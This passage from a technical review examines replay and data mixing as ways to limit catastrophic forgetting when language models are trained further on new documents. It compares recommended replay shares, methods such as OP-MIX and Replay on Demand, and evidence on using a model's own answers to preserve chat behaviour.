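For arXiv papers the constants are $A=1523$, $B=544$, $\alpha=0.74$, $\beta=0.30$ and $E=0.06$. Take the model with 334 million parameters and 9 million tokens of papers. Then $D^{\beta}$ is about 122 and $N^{\alpha}$ about 2.03 million, so without replay the middle term is

$$\frac{1523 \times 122}{2{,}030{,}000} \approx 0.092$$

With 1% replay, $1+Bp$ is 6.44. Raised to the power 0.74 this is about 3.97, and dividing 0.092 by it gives 0.023. The same calculation for every share in the experiment gives:

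| Replay share | Middle term | Total rise in loss, including $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.092 | 0.152 |
| 0.1% | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 0.5% | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.083 |
| 5% | 0.008 | 0.068 |

The first percentage point of replay removes about 75% of the middle term, and the next four remove another 17%. The 1% recommendation is based on this difference.

Replay can't remove $E$, however. Bethune and colleagues explain that the loss would rise somewhat even if the new training used only web text, because pre-training ends with a very low learning rate and raising it again undoes part of the benefit. With $E$ included, 1% replay prevents only 45% of the predicted rise in this example, so the claim in the paper's abstract that 1% "prevents the model from forgetting" is too strong here.

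The formula also implies that no single share suits every model. Forgetting depends on $(1+Bp)N$, so a smaller model needs more replay to reach the same middle term. To match the 0.023 above, the 41-million-parameter model would need about 9.5% replay, which is beyond the range the researchers tested, and the 1.27-billion-parameter model would need about 0.13%.

The domain also matters. For the same model and amount of text, the middle term without replay is 0.220 for mathematics problems and 0.036 for Wikipedia. With 1% replay, it falls to 0.008 for mathematics and 0.018 for Wikipedia. The mathematics problems are much less like web text, so training on them does more damage, but a little replay also prevents more of that damage.

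The formula fits closely, with an average error of 0.48% of the loss for arXiv papers. Formulas fitted only to the smaller models and datasets predicted the losses for larger ones to within 0.83% on average. But the differences between replay shares are also small. If the loss on web text is about 3, an error of 0.48% is 0.014, almost as large as the gap between 1% and 5% replay in the table. The formula is therefore good evidence that a little replay helps a lot, but weak evidence for choosing between 1% and 5%.

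### Why 1% does not carry over to chat behaviour

Bethune and colleagues replayed web text and tested the models on more web text from the same collection. They used base models, which had no chat behaviour to lose, and did not test whether any model followed instructions. We therefore can't infer the value of $B$ for chats from a large value for web text.

A serious change in behaviour can also barely affect the average loss. Suppose a chat model gives the end marker a probability of 0.9 after a 300-token answer, and training on documents reduces this to 0.1. The loss on that token rises by 2.2, but the average over the answer rises by only 0.007. That is about the size of the middle term with 5% replay, which looks like almost no forgetting, yet the model now usually fails to stop. Web text contains no end markers, so the loss on web text would not change.

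A percentage also does not specify the total amount of replay. In one run with a 1% share, the model reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, when it had trained on about 600,000 tokens of web text. Bethune and colleagues normally used fresh web text throughout. When they limited the supply for their smallest model, long runs repeated the same passages many times. The model overfitted to those passages, and its loss on other web text rose.

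If a developer applied the 1% rule to chats, a run of 10 million tokens would include 100,000 tokens of chat data, or about 330 answers of 300 tokens each. So few answers can hardly cover the range of requests an assistant receives.

Researchers could fit the same kind of formula to chat behaviour by training chat models on several amounts of documents with several instruction shares, then measuring the loss on unseen chats and the IFEval score. The IFEval score might need a different formula, because each reply passes or fails as a whole and the score could change little for a long period, then drop suddenly.

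### Comparing the recommended shares

The table lists the main figures and what each refers to. The 50% figure is the share the researchers used, not a recommendation based on trying different shares.

| Source | Share | Material replayed | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 1% | Original pre-training text | Loss on that kind of text |
| Chen and colleagues | 5–15% | Text from earlier domains | General abilities |
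| Wang and colleagues | 10% | Texts stating old facts | Recall of those facts |
| Thinking Machines | 30% | The model's own chats | IFEval |
| *InstructReplay* | 50% of examples | The model's own chats | IFEval and four other tests |

Chen and colleagues base their range on six papers about continued pre-training, including work that adapted Llama 2 to Japanese and Chinese. They add that the best share depends on the task and the model. The range is a reasonable starting point for teaching a model a new language or subject while keeping its general knowledge, but it is for the share of earlier text, not instruction data.

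The 10% figure comes from the experiments with invented biographies. Wang and colleagues report that a model retained a substantial amount of its old knowledge when replay made up only 10% of the mixture. The test was whether the model could complete statements about a person's birthday or employer, and the replayed texts stated exactly these kinds of facts.

The results are different when the original texts are missing and the model has to write the replay data itself. Wang and colleagues prompted the model to generate old knowledge, using the fragments of the new texts that it attended to most. They then measured how often a 160-million-parameter model correctly predicted the first token of an old fact. Before the new training, it did so about 95% of the time.

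| Share of generated replay | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55.9% |
| 33% | 54.9% |
| 20% | 49.8% |
| 10% | 22.0% |

Here 10% was clearly too little, while going from 20% to 50% raised accuracy by only 6 points. The quality of the replayed data mattered more than its share. An older method, which prompts the model with a special token, reached only 21.0% accuracy even at a 50% share, less than half of what the newer method achieved at 20%. Freezing the model's first six layers also made a small share more effective, raising accuracy at 10% from 22.0% to 44.8%.

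The figures for instruction data are higher, but they come from few experiments. Thinking Machines tried several proportions with one model. *InstructReplay* used equal numbers of new and replayed examples, which worked well but doesn't show that half was necessary. In the experiment with Basque documents, chats made up only 9% of the tokens, and human judges still preferred the resulting model. Some alignment researchers mix their synthetic documents one to one with web text, which is a different kind of replay.

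Even with perfect data, the best share would depend on how much a developer values the old abilities compared with the new ones. *Replay on Demand* makes this explicit. If a model trains on a fixed replay share $r$ until it converges, the old text has a weight relative to the new of

$$\kappa = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

A replay share of 10% gives the old text one-ninth of the weight of the new, and a share of 50% gives them equal weight. Counting every token equally would require a far larger share. The Nemotron model in that work had about 20 trillion tokens of pre-training and 5 billion tokens of new text, so the old text would need 4,000 times the weight of the new ($\kappa = 4{,}000$), and replay would make up about 99.98% of the mixture. Choosing any practical share therefore means accepting some loss on the old text in order to learn the new.

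### OP-MIX: estimating the share before training

The obvious way to choose a share is to train the model several times with different mixtures and compare the results, but this is expensive. Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, introduced a cheaper method called OP-MIX. When a new dataset arrives, it works as follows:

1. Train one small LoRA adapter on the new data and another on the old data, both starting from the current model. To make the estimates more realistic, each adapter also gets 10% of the other kind of data.
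2. Blend the two adapters in nine proportions, from 10% new to 90% new. A blend with a share $\alpha$ of new data has the weights $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$, and stands in for a model trained on that mixture.
3. Measure the loss of each blend on the old and new domains. This requires no further training.
4. Fit a smooth curve to the losses for each domain, and find the share with the lowest average loss. A small penalty discourages mixtures that are very uneven.
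5. Discard the adapters and train the full model on the chosen mixture.

Hu and colleagues tested OP-MIX on base models with 150 million to 530 million parameters, training them on five kinds of text one after another. To check the mixtures it chose, they also ran full training on a range of mixtures. OP-MIX's loss averaged 0.9% above that of the best mixture, compared with 2.9% for a fixed replay share of 10%. OP-MIX nearly matched retraining on all the data together, with up to 66% less computation.

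They credit the 10% rule to Bethune and colleagues, who tested no share above 5%. In a separate comparison, when the smallest model was trained on its second dataset, its loss on the old text rose by 1.0% with 10% replay, but fell by 1.4% with 30% replay and by 2.5% with OP-MIX, which chose a share of about 42%. Its loss on the new text was slightly higher with more replay, at 2.532 with 10%, 2.554 with 30% and 2.564 with OP-MIX.

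In six other cases, the best share of old data ranged from 41% to 92%. These shares are far above 1%, partly because the method has a different objective, which is the average loss over all domains, weighted equally. The old text therefore counts for more each time another domain is added. A developer who gave the newest documents twice as much weight would get a different best share from the same adapters.

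The exact share of instruction data may not matter much once it is near the best one. When the researchers halved or doubled the adapters' learning rate, the chosen share moved by about 5 percentage points, but the final average loss changed by no more than 0.001.

OP-MIX also worked on a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned to use tools, then to answer science questions, and finally to answer medical ones. Its average accuracy on the three tasks was 60.0%, about the same as the 60.2% from self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that also sees the correct answer. OP-MIX needed 95% less computation. The result doesn't show whether the model remained a good general assistant, because OP-MIX replayed the earlier tasks and the researchers measured accuracy on those same tasks.

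The method could be adapted to preserve chat behaviour. A developer would train one adapter on the documents and another on instruction data, blend them in different proportions, and test each blend on IFEval and on the documents. It is an open question whether blended adapters predict IFEval scores as well as they predict losses. A blend might also stop producing the end marker at a different proportion of instruction data than a model trained on the real mixture.

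### Replay on Demand: changing the share as training goes on

*Replay on Demand* lets the share of old examples vary during training instead of fixing it. At each step, the method draws twice as many candidates as the batch can hold, with roughly equal numbers of old and new examples, and trains on the highest-scoring half. It scores old examples against the original model's loss and new ones against the loss of a specialist, a copy of the model trained on the new documents alone until it stopped improving.

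Suppose the model's loss on a legal document is 2.0 and the specialist's is 1.8, so the document scores 0.2. An old web page whose loss has risen from 1.20 to 1.35 scores only 0.15, so the legal document goes into the batch. After more training, the model's loss on similar legal documents has fallen to 1.9. They now score 0.1, so the web page goes into the batch instead.

The researchers trained Nemotron and Qwen base models on legal and German text, with around 12 billion tokens per run. Replayed data reached 19–32% of the batch towards the end. The method also selected which data to replay. In one German run, it sampled the kinds of text most vulnerable to forgetting at up to 2.1 times their share of the pool, and sampled material the model had retained well, such as mathematics textbooks, less often.

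These choices mattered as well as the total amount. In a comparison with the same average replay share, letting old and new examples compete gave better learning and less forgetting than holding the share constant. The results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on German text show both the benefit and a limitation:

| Training | Loss on German text | Rise in loss on general text | Drop on ability tests |
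|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
| Fixed replay, 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
| *Replay on Demand* | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 points |

With this method, Qwen learned German slightly better than with fixed replay, and its loss on general text stayed almost as low, but it lost more of its abilities, especially in reasoning and mathematics. Qwen's pre-training text is not public, so the researchers replayed Nemotron's instead. They suggest that the loss on this substitute text is a poorer guide to what Qwen has forgotten. With Nemotron, where they could replay the model's own text, the method also preserved abilities better than fixed replay. On legal text, scores on the ability tests fell by 4.9 points, compared with 6.7 for a fixed share of 10%. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

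A small model can do the extra work of scoring candidates for a large one. The researchers recorded the batches that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model selected and used them to train a 35-billion-parameter one. The larger model's loss on general text rose by 0.024, compared with 0.027 with a fixed 32% share of replay data and 0.483 with no replay.

The ability tests were all multiple-choice, and the models had no chat training. If a developer used chats as the old examples, the scoring rule could give low scores to chats where the model had lost the most important behaviour. The rule averages the loss over every token, so a chat whose end marker had become improbable would score only about 0.007, as in the earlier example. Almost any half-learned document would score higher and be selected for the batch first. A version for chat models would probably have to give extra weight to the tokens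 that control the conversation, or raise the instruction share whenever a checkpoint did worse on a behavioural test.

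## Which instruction examples protect behaviour best?

A developer who mixes chats into document training can take the answers from the model's original post-training data, public instruction sets, a stronger model, or the model itself before the new training. The evidence is strongest for the model's own answers. The original data might work just as well, but few developers release it, and none of the experiments below compares the two directly.

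### What changes when someone else writes the answers

Take a model that stops at some point in a reply with probability 0.9. If it learns from its own sampled answers, the gradient for the end marker's score averages zero, so training has no systematic reason to change it. Now suppose a stronger model wrote the answers, and it stops at that point only 60% of the time. At the start of training, the average gradient for the score of token $x$ is

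$$\pi(x) - r(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the original model's distribution and $r$ is the writer's. For the end marker this is $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, so training lowers its score until the model also stops 60% of the time. By then the KL divergence from the original model is 0.23. The stronger model's answers may well be better, but the original behaviour has still changed.

When the original model writes the answers, $r$ equals $\pi$, and the average loss is a constant plus the forward KL divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,q)$, where $q$ is the model in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that forward KL uses samples from the target distribution, which here is the original model, while reverse KL, $D(q\,\|\,\pi)$, uses samples from the model in training.

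The forward penalty is large when the new model makes the original model's replies improbable, but it is much less sensitive to new habits. Suppose that after document training a model replies as before 95% of the time and writes a news report the other 5%, whereas the original model would have written one only once in a million replies. The forward divergence is only 0.05, while the reverse divergence is 0.49. Self-generated replay therefore preserves old behaviour better than it prevents unwanted new behaviour.

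### The model's own answers compared with other writers'

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with chats. The model kept more of its chat ability when Qwen3-8B had generated the answers in those chats than when the larger Qwen3-32B had. Thinking Machines gives no scores for this comparison, so we don't know how large the difference was.

*InstructReplay* varied the rehearsal data while training three small chat models on short questions and answers. The table shows the average change in IFEval score and the average drop across five general tests, both in points.

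| Material rehearsed | IFEval | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new training answers, with a KL penalty | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text the model wrote without a request, with a KL penalty | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| A public dataset's answers to general requests | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| The model's own answers to the same requests | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| The model's own answers, with a KL penalty | −2.6 | 2.4 |

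The fairest way to test whether it matters who wrote the answers is to compare the public dataset's answers with the model's own answers without a KL penalty, because both versions used the same requests and the same form of loss function. Using the model's own answers cut the average loss by more than half. The models learned about the same amount of new material in every version.

The advantage on IFEval alone is less certain, because the 3.4-point gap is only about 24 replies out of 720 (120 prompts in each of six settings). Nearly all of the public answers' effect on MMLU came from one model, SmolLM3, which lost 18.2 points in one subject and 12.3 in the other. Keeping replies at their original length is not enough to prevent losses. On mathematics problems, models trained with the public answers kept their original reply length but still lost 4.3 points, compared with 0.3 for models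 trained with their own answers.

The self-generated answers didn't have to be good, because the aim is to reproduce what the model already does, including its mistakes. The researchers never checked the answers for correctness, and between 34% and 41% of them were cut off at a limit of 512 tokens.

### Rebuilding a lost instruction set

Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to reconstruct the kind of data Meta used to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write a request, as Sainz and colleagues did for their Basque model. They repeated this 100,000 times. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then each wrote three answers to every request. The same models scored all nine answers from 1 to 5, and the answer with the highest average score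 went into the dataset.

Marek and colleagues doubt that chat models can reliably write requests, because instruction tuning usually leaves the request out of the loss. Llama did produce usable requests here, but nobody outside Meta can check the assumption that they resemble Meta's real data.

Ding and Wang mixed 83% general data with 17% medical questions and trained Llama for one pass. They compared their dataset with eight public ones, keeping the total size the same. These are some of the results, as percentages:

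| General data | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 81.0 | 23.3 | 39.0 |
| GenQA | 80.4 | 15.4 | 35.9 |
| Tulu V2 Mix | 82.7 | 16.6 | 37.5 |
| WildChat | 81.3 | 22.1 | 38.4 |
| Evol-Instruct | 82.5 | 22.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama's own answers, one per request | 81.3 | 23.1 | 38.8 |
| Llama's own answers, best of three | 81.7 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
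| Best of nine answers from three models | 81.9 | 23.3 | 39.2 |

The reconstructed set had the highest average, but the large differences were in mathematics, not instruction following. IFEval scores rose slightly with seven of the eight public sets, and Tulu V2 Mix had the highest. Ding and Wang suggest that many public sets contain too much generic conversation and too little hard reasoning.

Llama's own unfiltered answers only tied with Evol-Instruct, the best public set. Choosing the best of three answers raised the average by 0.25 points, and including the two other models added another 0.15. With one training run for each dataset, these gains are too small to show that a stronger model's answers help. They also don't contradict Thinking Machines' result, since most of these tests measure correctness rather than unchanged behaviour.

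Ding and Wang also didn't report a run on medical questions alone, so we can't tell how much forgetting there was to prevent. They used a very low learning rate, 0.000001, and the medical data already came as questions and answers. Their experiment provides useful evidence about which public sets harm mathematics, but little about how to protect a chat model fine-tuned on plain documents.

### Do the answers need a request?

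Some researchers let the model write without a request. Marek and colleagues gave the Llama 3.2 chat model only the token that marks the beginning of a text. Its output resembled pre-training text and included the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

Replaying self-generated examples worked well in the experiments. A tiny model that learned four number tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting, lost the earlier tasks completely without replay and kept them all when it replayed examples it had generated. A 205-million-parameter model trained on web text and then on mathematics forgot little with a KL penalty, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. The same was true when Llama learned Verilog, with self-generated text protecting it as well as text from OLMo 3's collection. But that experiment didn't test whether Llama still behaved as an assistant.

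Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, found that text generated by the model itself can reduce forgetting more than real data. They trained the base model OLMo 1B on mathematics problems mixed with an equal amount of other data.

| Data mixed in | Earlier abilities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| None | 23.6 | 29.5 |
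| A random sample of its pre-training text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| Its own answers to the new problems | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Its own text, written without a request | 27.4 | 26.0 |

The researchers suspect that the real pre-training text did poorly because it is noisy. It may also have done poorly because a random sample of a huge collection contains much that a small model never learned well, so replaying it involves new learning as well as rehearsal. Many of the model's own answers to the new problems were wrong and conflicted with the correct answers to the same problems. No mixture can resolve this, so a developer should not take replay requests from the new training set.

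For a chat model, however, requests matter a lot. In *InstructReplay*, rehearsing text generated without a request left an IFEval loss of 14.2 points, compared with 2.6 points for answers to requests, with the same number of tokens and the same KL penalty. Text generated without a request exercises a model's knowledge and style but gives it no practice in answering a user. Bansal and Sanghavi also got good results with a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the behaviour they wanted to keep appeared even without a request: the text often contained the word "Wait", which such models produce before checking their work.

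### Why the model's own answers still do some harm

Training a model on its own answers reduces forgetting but can also cause a little. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B only on its own answers, its IFEval score fell. The company suggests this happened because a finite batch of samples rarely matches the model's probabilities exactly. If a batch contains ten points at which the model stops with probability 0.9, the sampled answers stop at exactly nine only 39% of the time. A learning rate that declined to zero kept the score from falling indefinitely, but it didn't recover.

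If this sampling noise is the cause, matching the original model's full probabilities should help. The gradient for a token's score is then $q(x)-\pi(x)$, which is exactly zero for every batch at the start of training. In *InstructReplay*, the IFEval score fell slightly less with this method, but the difference was only about 10 replies out of 720. Marek and colleagues also found that it beat the ordinary loss on Llama's self-generated text, which they attribute to noisy gradients and small batches. Both results fit the explanation, but a more direct test would repeat the Qwen3-32B experiment with full probabilities. This would require running the original model alongside the new one or storing its probabilities.

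### Can fresher answers help?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) studied how forgetting depends on the source of the answers used to teach the new task itself. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models to follow instructions, answer MMLU questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including mathematics and safety.

One group of models was trained to copy correct answers from the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and another to copy correct answers each model had given before training. A third used reinforcement learning, which keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to follow instructions, training on the larger model's answers raised its score by 25.2 points but lowered its score on other tasks by 27.8. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 18.4 points and lowered its score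 on other tasks by 3.4. On this task, training on the model's own earlier answers caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's, but still much more than reinforcement learning for a similar gain.

Chen and colleagues then had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass over the data. This nearly eliminated the extra forgetting, and the models did about as well on the new task as with the larger model's answers, or better. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so Chen and colleagues credit the fresh answers rather than the penalty.

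To explain this, they simulated a model as a probability curve with one hump for old knowledge and another for the new task. Training on fixed examples of the new task pulled probability away from the old hump, whereas training on the model's own current samples moved the new hump and left the old one largely intact. When the curve had only one hump, fixed examples caused slightly less forgetting. The simulation is therefore a helpful explanation only if a language model is more like the two-hump curve than the one-hump curve.

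This doesn't mean replay answers should be refreshed too. Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers so that training would change the model in a useful direction, whereas replay answers should preserve its original behaviour. Collecting new replay answers from a model that had already drifted would reinforce the drift. Fresh answers can restore old behaviour only if something else still preserves it, such as the fixed teacher in on-policy distillation.

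### Using the original post-training data

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, had an option that most developers lack. Jupiter-N is based on Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model whose post-training data NVIDIA has published. Drayson's company, Locai Labs, trained it on Welsh, British culture and the use of a computer terminal, and mixed in three kinds of replay:

- 8,200 answers by Nemotron to requests from UltraChat, a public dataset, some with written reasoning and some without.
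- 2,060 longer examples of Nemotron's reasoning.
- 15,000 conversations from NVIDIA's original instruction-following data.

Drayson reports that on-policy data made up 22% of the examples. That figure matches all three kinds combined, although the third comes from NVIDIA's dataset. The examples that Nemotron wrote for replay were about 9% of the total. All three kinds supplied just under 10% of the tokens in the full dataset because the terminal sessions were very long.

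With reasoning off, the IFEval score rose from 79.9% to 81.0%, and with reasoning on it stayed at 90.2%. GSM8K rose from 93.6% to 94.0%. The recipe worked, but Drayson trained no 120-billion-parameter version without replay for comparison. Using LoRA and training mostly on conversations could also have limited the forgetting.

In trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with reasoning on, training on the new data lowered IFEval from 88.7% to 86.1%, and replaying Nemotron's own answers alongside it brought the score back to 88.2%. GSM8K fell from 85.8% to 81.7% and was still only 81.1% with replay. Drayson cautions that other settings changed between runs, and the IFEval recovery amounts to only about 11 prompts. With reasoning off, IFEval was still 3.7 points below the original model's score with replay, and 6.8 points below after Welsh chats were added. Drayson therefore included NVIDIA's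 original data in the final mixture, but no trial measured the effect of that data separately.

The original instruction data may not be the best choice, even when available. Developers often follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which changes how the model replies. Mixing in the old examples would then pull the model back towards how it replied before reinforcement learning, whereas examples generated by the finished model would reflect all of its training.

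### Variety, and aiming replay at particular abilities

Indirect evidence favours broad coverage, but none of these experiments changed only the variety of requests while keeping their number fixed. In the experiments with invented biographies, models forgot less when replay covered every person once than when it covered half of them twice. In *InstructReplay*, a KL penalty on the new domain's short answers hardly protected IFEval scores, although it also covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the other versions.

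Adding more data of the same kind seems to matter less. When Bansal and Sanghavi mixed in self-generated text equal to only 10% of their mathematics data, the average score on earlier abilities was 27.6, about the same as with ten times as much. Varying the sampling temperature between 0.6 and 1.2 also made little difference. Both results come from a small base model, and a chat model may need more examples to cover the different kinds of reply it gives.

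Replay seems to protect the abilities it exercises. Drayson's replay requests for the small Nemotron model covered chat and instruction following. With reasoning turned on, instruction following recovered but mathematics didn't. Some of the public sets that Ding and Wang tried preserved IFEval scores, while mathematics scores fell by 7 or 8 points. A developer who wants to keep mathematics, code or structured output should therefore include requests for each.

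*Replay on Demand* shows that a program can identify what needs protection. The researchers sorted the general text into categories of knowledge and compared how much a Nemotron model forgot in each category with and without replay. For each extra point of forgetting in a category without replay, 0.93 points remained with fixed replay at 17% of the mixture, and 0.78 at 32%. When replay targeted the examples the model was losing, only 0.39 points remained, at an average share of 24%. These were categories of pre-training text, but a developer could do something similar with chats by training briefly on the documents alone, testing many kinds of request, and adding more examples of the kinds on which the model got worse the most.

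Safety needs particular attention, because a model's own answers contain refusals only if some of the requests call for them. *InstructReplay* didn't test whether its replay also preserved safety or the ability to handle long texts.

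## Does mixing make the model learn the new material less well?

Mixing makes a model learn less from the new documents if the chats replace some of the training steps on those documents. If the developer adds steps for the chats instead, so that the model sees each document as many times as it would without mixing, it often learns only slightly less. In some experiments, replay even improved learning of the new material.

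Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 steps and gives a share $\rho$ of them to replay. With $\rho=0.3$, the documents get only 700 steps. To give them the full 1,000, the run has to last

$$\frac{1000}{1-\rho} = \frac{1000}{0.7} \approx 1{,}429 \text{ steps}$$

The extra steps don't remove every drawback of mixing, because replay can also reverse some of the new learning. In the two-weight network, four steps on the document alone bring the output for the document down to 0.06, close to the correct value of 0. Eight steps on an equal mixture give the document the same total weight, but the output is still 0.32, because the chat example raises $w_1$ again whenever the chat answer drops below 1. The network still reaches the right answer, but it needs more steps than calculated above.

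How well the model learns the new material also depends on how well the developer chooses the mixture. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) trained a base model further on mathematics. Mathematics data alone raised the average mathematics score from 8.9 to 32.8 but lowered the general score from 52.8 to 41.4. A mixture chosen by RegMix, an existing method, kept the general score at 53.2 but raised the mathematics score to only 27.6. With a mixture chosen by an agent trained with reinforcement learning, the general score was 54.0 and the mathematics score was 32.5, almost as high as with mathematics data alone.

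### Replay that improved the target itself

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, nearly all of them web text. Only 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain, which was mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instruction following (Flan). They measured the models' loss on unseen text from that domain.

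The experiment used the same total number of steps and the same number of target steps with and without replay. The 4 million target tokens fill about one batch, so 64 repetitions take 64 of the run's 1,024 steps. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains on web text for 960 steps and then on the target for 64. With 75% replay, it trains on web text for 768 steps and then on the mixture for 256. Both models train on the same amount of each kind of data in a different order, so replay doesn't reduce the amount of training on the target.

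To show how much an improvement in loss is worth, Kotha and Liang convert it into "data efficiency". They trained a reference method on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens and fitted a curve to its loss:

$$L(D) = aD^b + c$$

For any training strategy $S$, $D(S)$ is the number of target tokens at which the curve reaches that strategy's loss. The improvement of strategy $S_2$ over $S_1$ is $D(S_2)/D(S_1)$. If the reference method would need 8 million tokens to match ordinary fine-tuning and 15 million to match fine-tuning with replay, the improvement from replay is 15/8, or about 1.88 times.

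The table gives the improvement from the best replay share in each case.

| Target | Fine-tuning | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87× | 2.06× |
| FineMath | 1.49× | 1.85× |
| StarCoder | 1.09× | 1.53× |

"Fine-tuning" here means starting a new learning-rate schedule on a finished model. In "mid-training", one schedule covers the whole run, and the target data come at the end, when the learning rate falls sharply. Each column compares the same procedure with and without replay.

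The caption of the paper's opening figure lists 1.87 and 2.06 as results for FineMath, while the text lists both for Flan. The 2.06 almost certainly belongs to Flan. When Kotha and Liang also moved some target data into the first stage of mid-training, the best improvements were 2.49 times for FineMath and 4.80 times for Flan. They report that replay alone achieved 67.4% and 46.0% of these gains, respectively, on a logarithmic scale. Those percentages fit 1.85 for FineMath and 2.06 for Flan, but not 2.06 for FineMath.

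Switching from fine-tuning to mid-training helped more than replay did, improving data efficiency by 2.77 times for Flan and 9.92 times for StarCoder. Someone who downloads a finished model can't make that switch, so Kotha and Liang urge developers to release checkpoints from before the final drop in the learning rate.

These results are from replaying web text. In the Flan runs, the replayed text helped a model learn to follow instructions, which is the reverse of mixing in instruction data to protect a model that is learning documents.

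### Why replay helped most when the target was rare

Replay helped a lot when the target data appeared only in the second stage. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the target data into the first stage, replay stopped helping and sometimes did harm.

Kotha and Liang suggest that ordinary fine-tuning falls short because the loss jumps at the start and then takes some steps to come back down. Replay makes the change of data less abrupt and lengthens fine-tuning, which gives the model more time to recover. The jump should be smaller for a model that was already trained on some of the target data in pre-training. Kotha and Liang regard this explanation as a loose hypothesis, since they haven't shown that the jump harms the final model.

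The other reason is that mixing reduces overfitting. The paper's example is a linear regression in 400 dimensions, where the correct weights for the new task are close to those for the old one. With fewer than 400 noisy new examples, the regression can fit every example exactly, including the noise. Mixing in old examples keeps the weights near the old ones, and therefore near the correct new ones. This restraint matters less for a model that has seen many target examples in pre-training.

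In the regression, a well-chosen penalty on large weights worked better than replay. Weight decay, the equivalent penalty for language models, helped little in the experiments, so replay seems to restrain the model in a way that weight decay doesn't.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, however. The web collection had filtered out code, so code was the target least like the web text. Yet replay helped least with code, and started to hurt at a smaller share than for the other targets. Old examples may usefully restrain a model only if the old and new tasks have enough in common, as they do in the regression.

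Replay also doesn't make up for leaving a subject out of pre-training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models whose pre-training included the domain data kept their advantage at every replay setting.

### Tests on 8-billion-parameter models

Kotha and Liang then tried replay on two practical tasks. For these, they kept the target data fixed and added training steps for replay, so the runs with replay were longer.

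In the first test, the Llama 3.1 chat model was trained on recorded demonstrations of people using websites. Accuracy was 32.9% with no other data mixed in, and mixing in instruction data from OpenHermes or UltraChat raised it by up to 4.5%. This worked better than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. Adjusting weight decay instead raised accuracy by less than 2%.

In the second, they trained the Llama 3.1 base model on 200 million tokens of Basque. Replaying general web text raised accuracy on a Basque test of common-sense reasoning by up to 2%. Replay reduced the Basque loss by less as the amount of Basque text grew, which fits the overfitting explanation, but the gain in accuracy persisted.

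Neither test covers a chat model learning from documents. The web-navigation test used a chat model and mixed in instruction data, but the new material was demonstrations. The Basque test used plain documents, but it trained a base model and mixed in web text instead of instruction data.

### Can questions about something else help a model learn documents?

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They taught the Llama 3.1 8B chat model the contents of 265 fictional stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The model then answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions without seeing the stories, giving a short explanation before each answer.

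The stories contain only about 1.6 million tokens, so the researchers had language models write up to 700 million tokens of training material from them. This material included documents that reworked a story using a study strategy, such as making a timeline, and questions with answers and short explanations. Every run also included 10% general web text, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of replaying web text.

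An equal mixture of documents and questions scored 67.0%, higher than either kind of material alone or mixtures with far more of one than the other. For comparison, the untrained model scored 65.3% with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt.

The researchers suspected that the model learned facts mainly from the documents and learned how to recall them mainly from the questions. To test this, they replaced the questions about the stories with questions about medical records from another benchmark, LongHealth. The model still answered more questions about the stories correctly than one trained on the story documents alone. Questions about the stories worked best, so the model evidently learned some facts from those questions too.

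The comparison counts only the tokens based on the stories, so the medical questions were extra training and didn't reduce the amount of story material the model saw. The result shows that unrelated examples can help when they are added to the documents, but not that they would still help if they replaced some of the documents to keep the total number of training tokens fixed.

A separate measurement may explain why the questions' subject mattered so little. The researchers compared the directions in which different data would change the weights of a small Qwen3 model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Questions about different subjects scored at least 0.94, while questions and documents about the same subject scored at most 0.26.

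Part of the benefit may come from matching the test format. The medical examples trained the model to explain briefly and then answer, as the test required. Accuracy was poor when the training answers left out the explanations. Ordinary chats about cooking or poetry might therefore help less than these medical questions did.

### Can extra steps make up for a small share?

Mixing did make the model learn the new material less well in one large experiment. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model for 5,000 steps on material about a small set of Wikipedia articles. They kept those steps fixed and added equal amounts of pre-training text and material about the rest of Wikipedia. The longest run had 200,000 steps, so the original 5,000 made up 2.5% of it.

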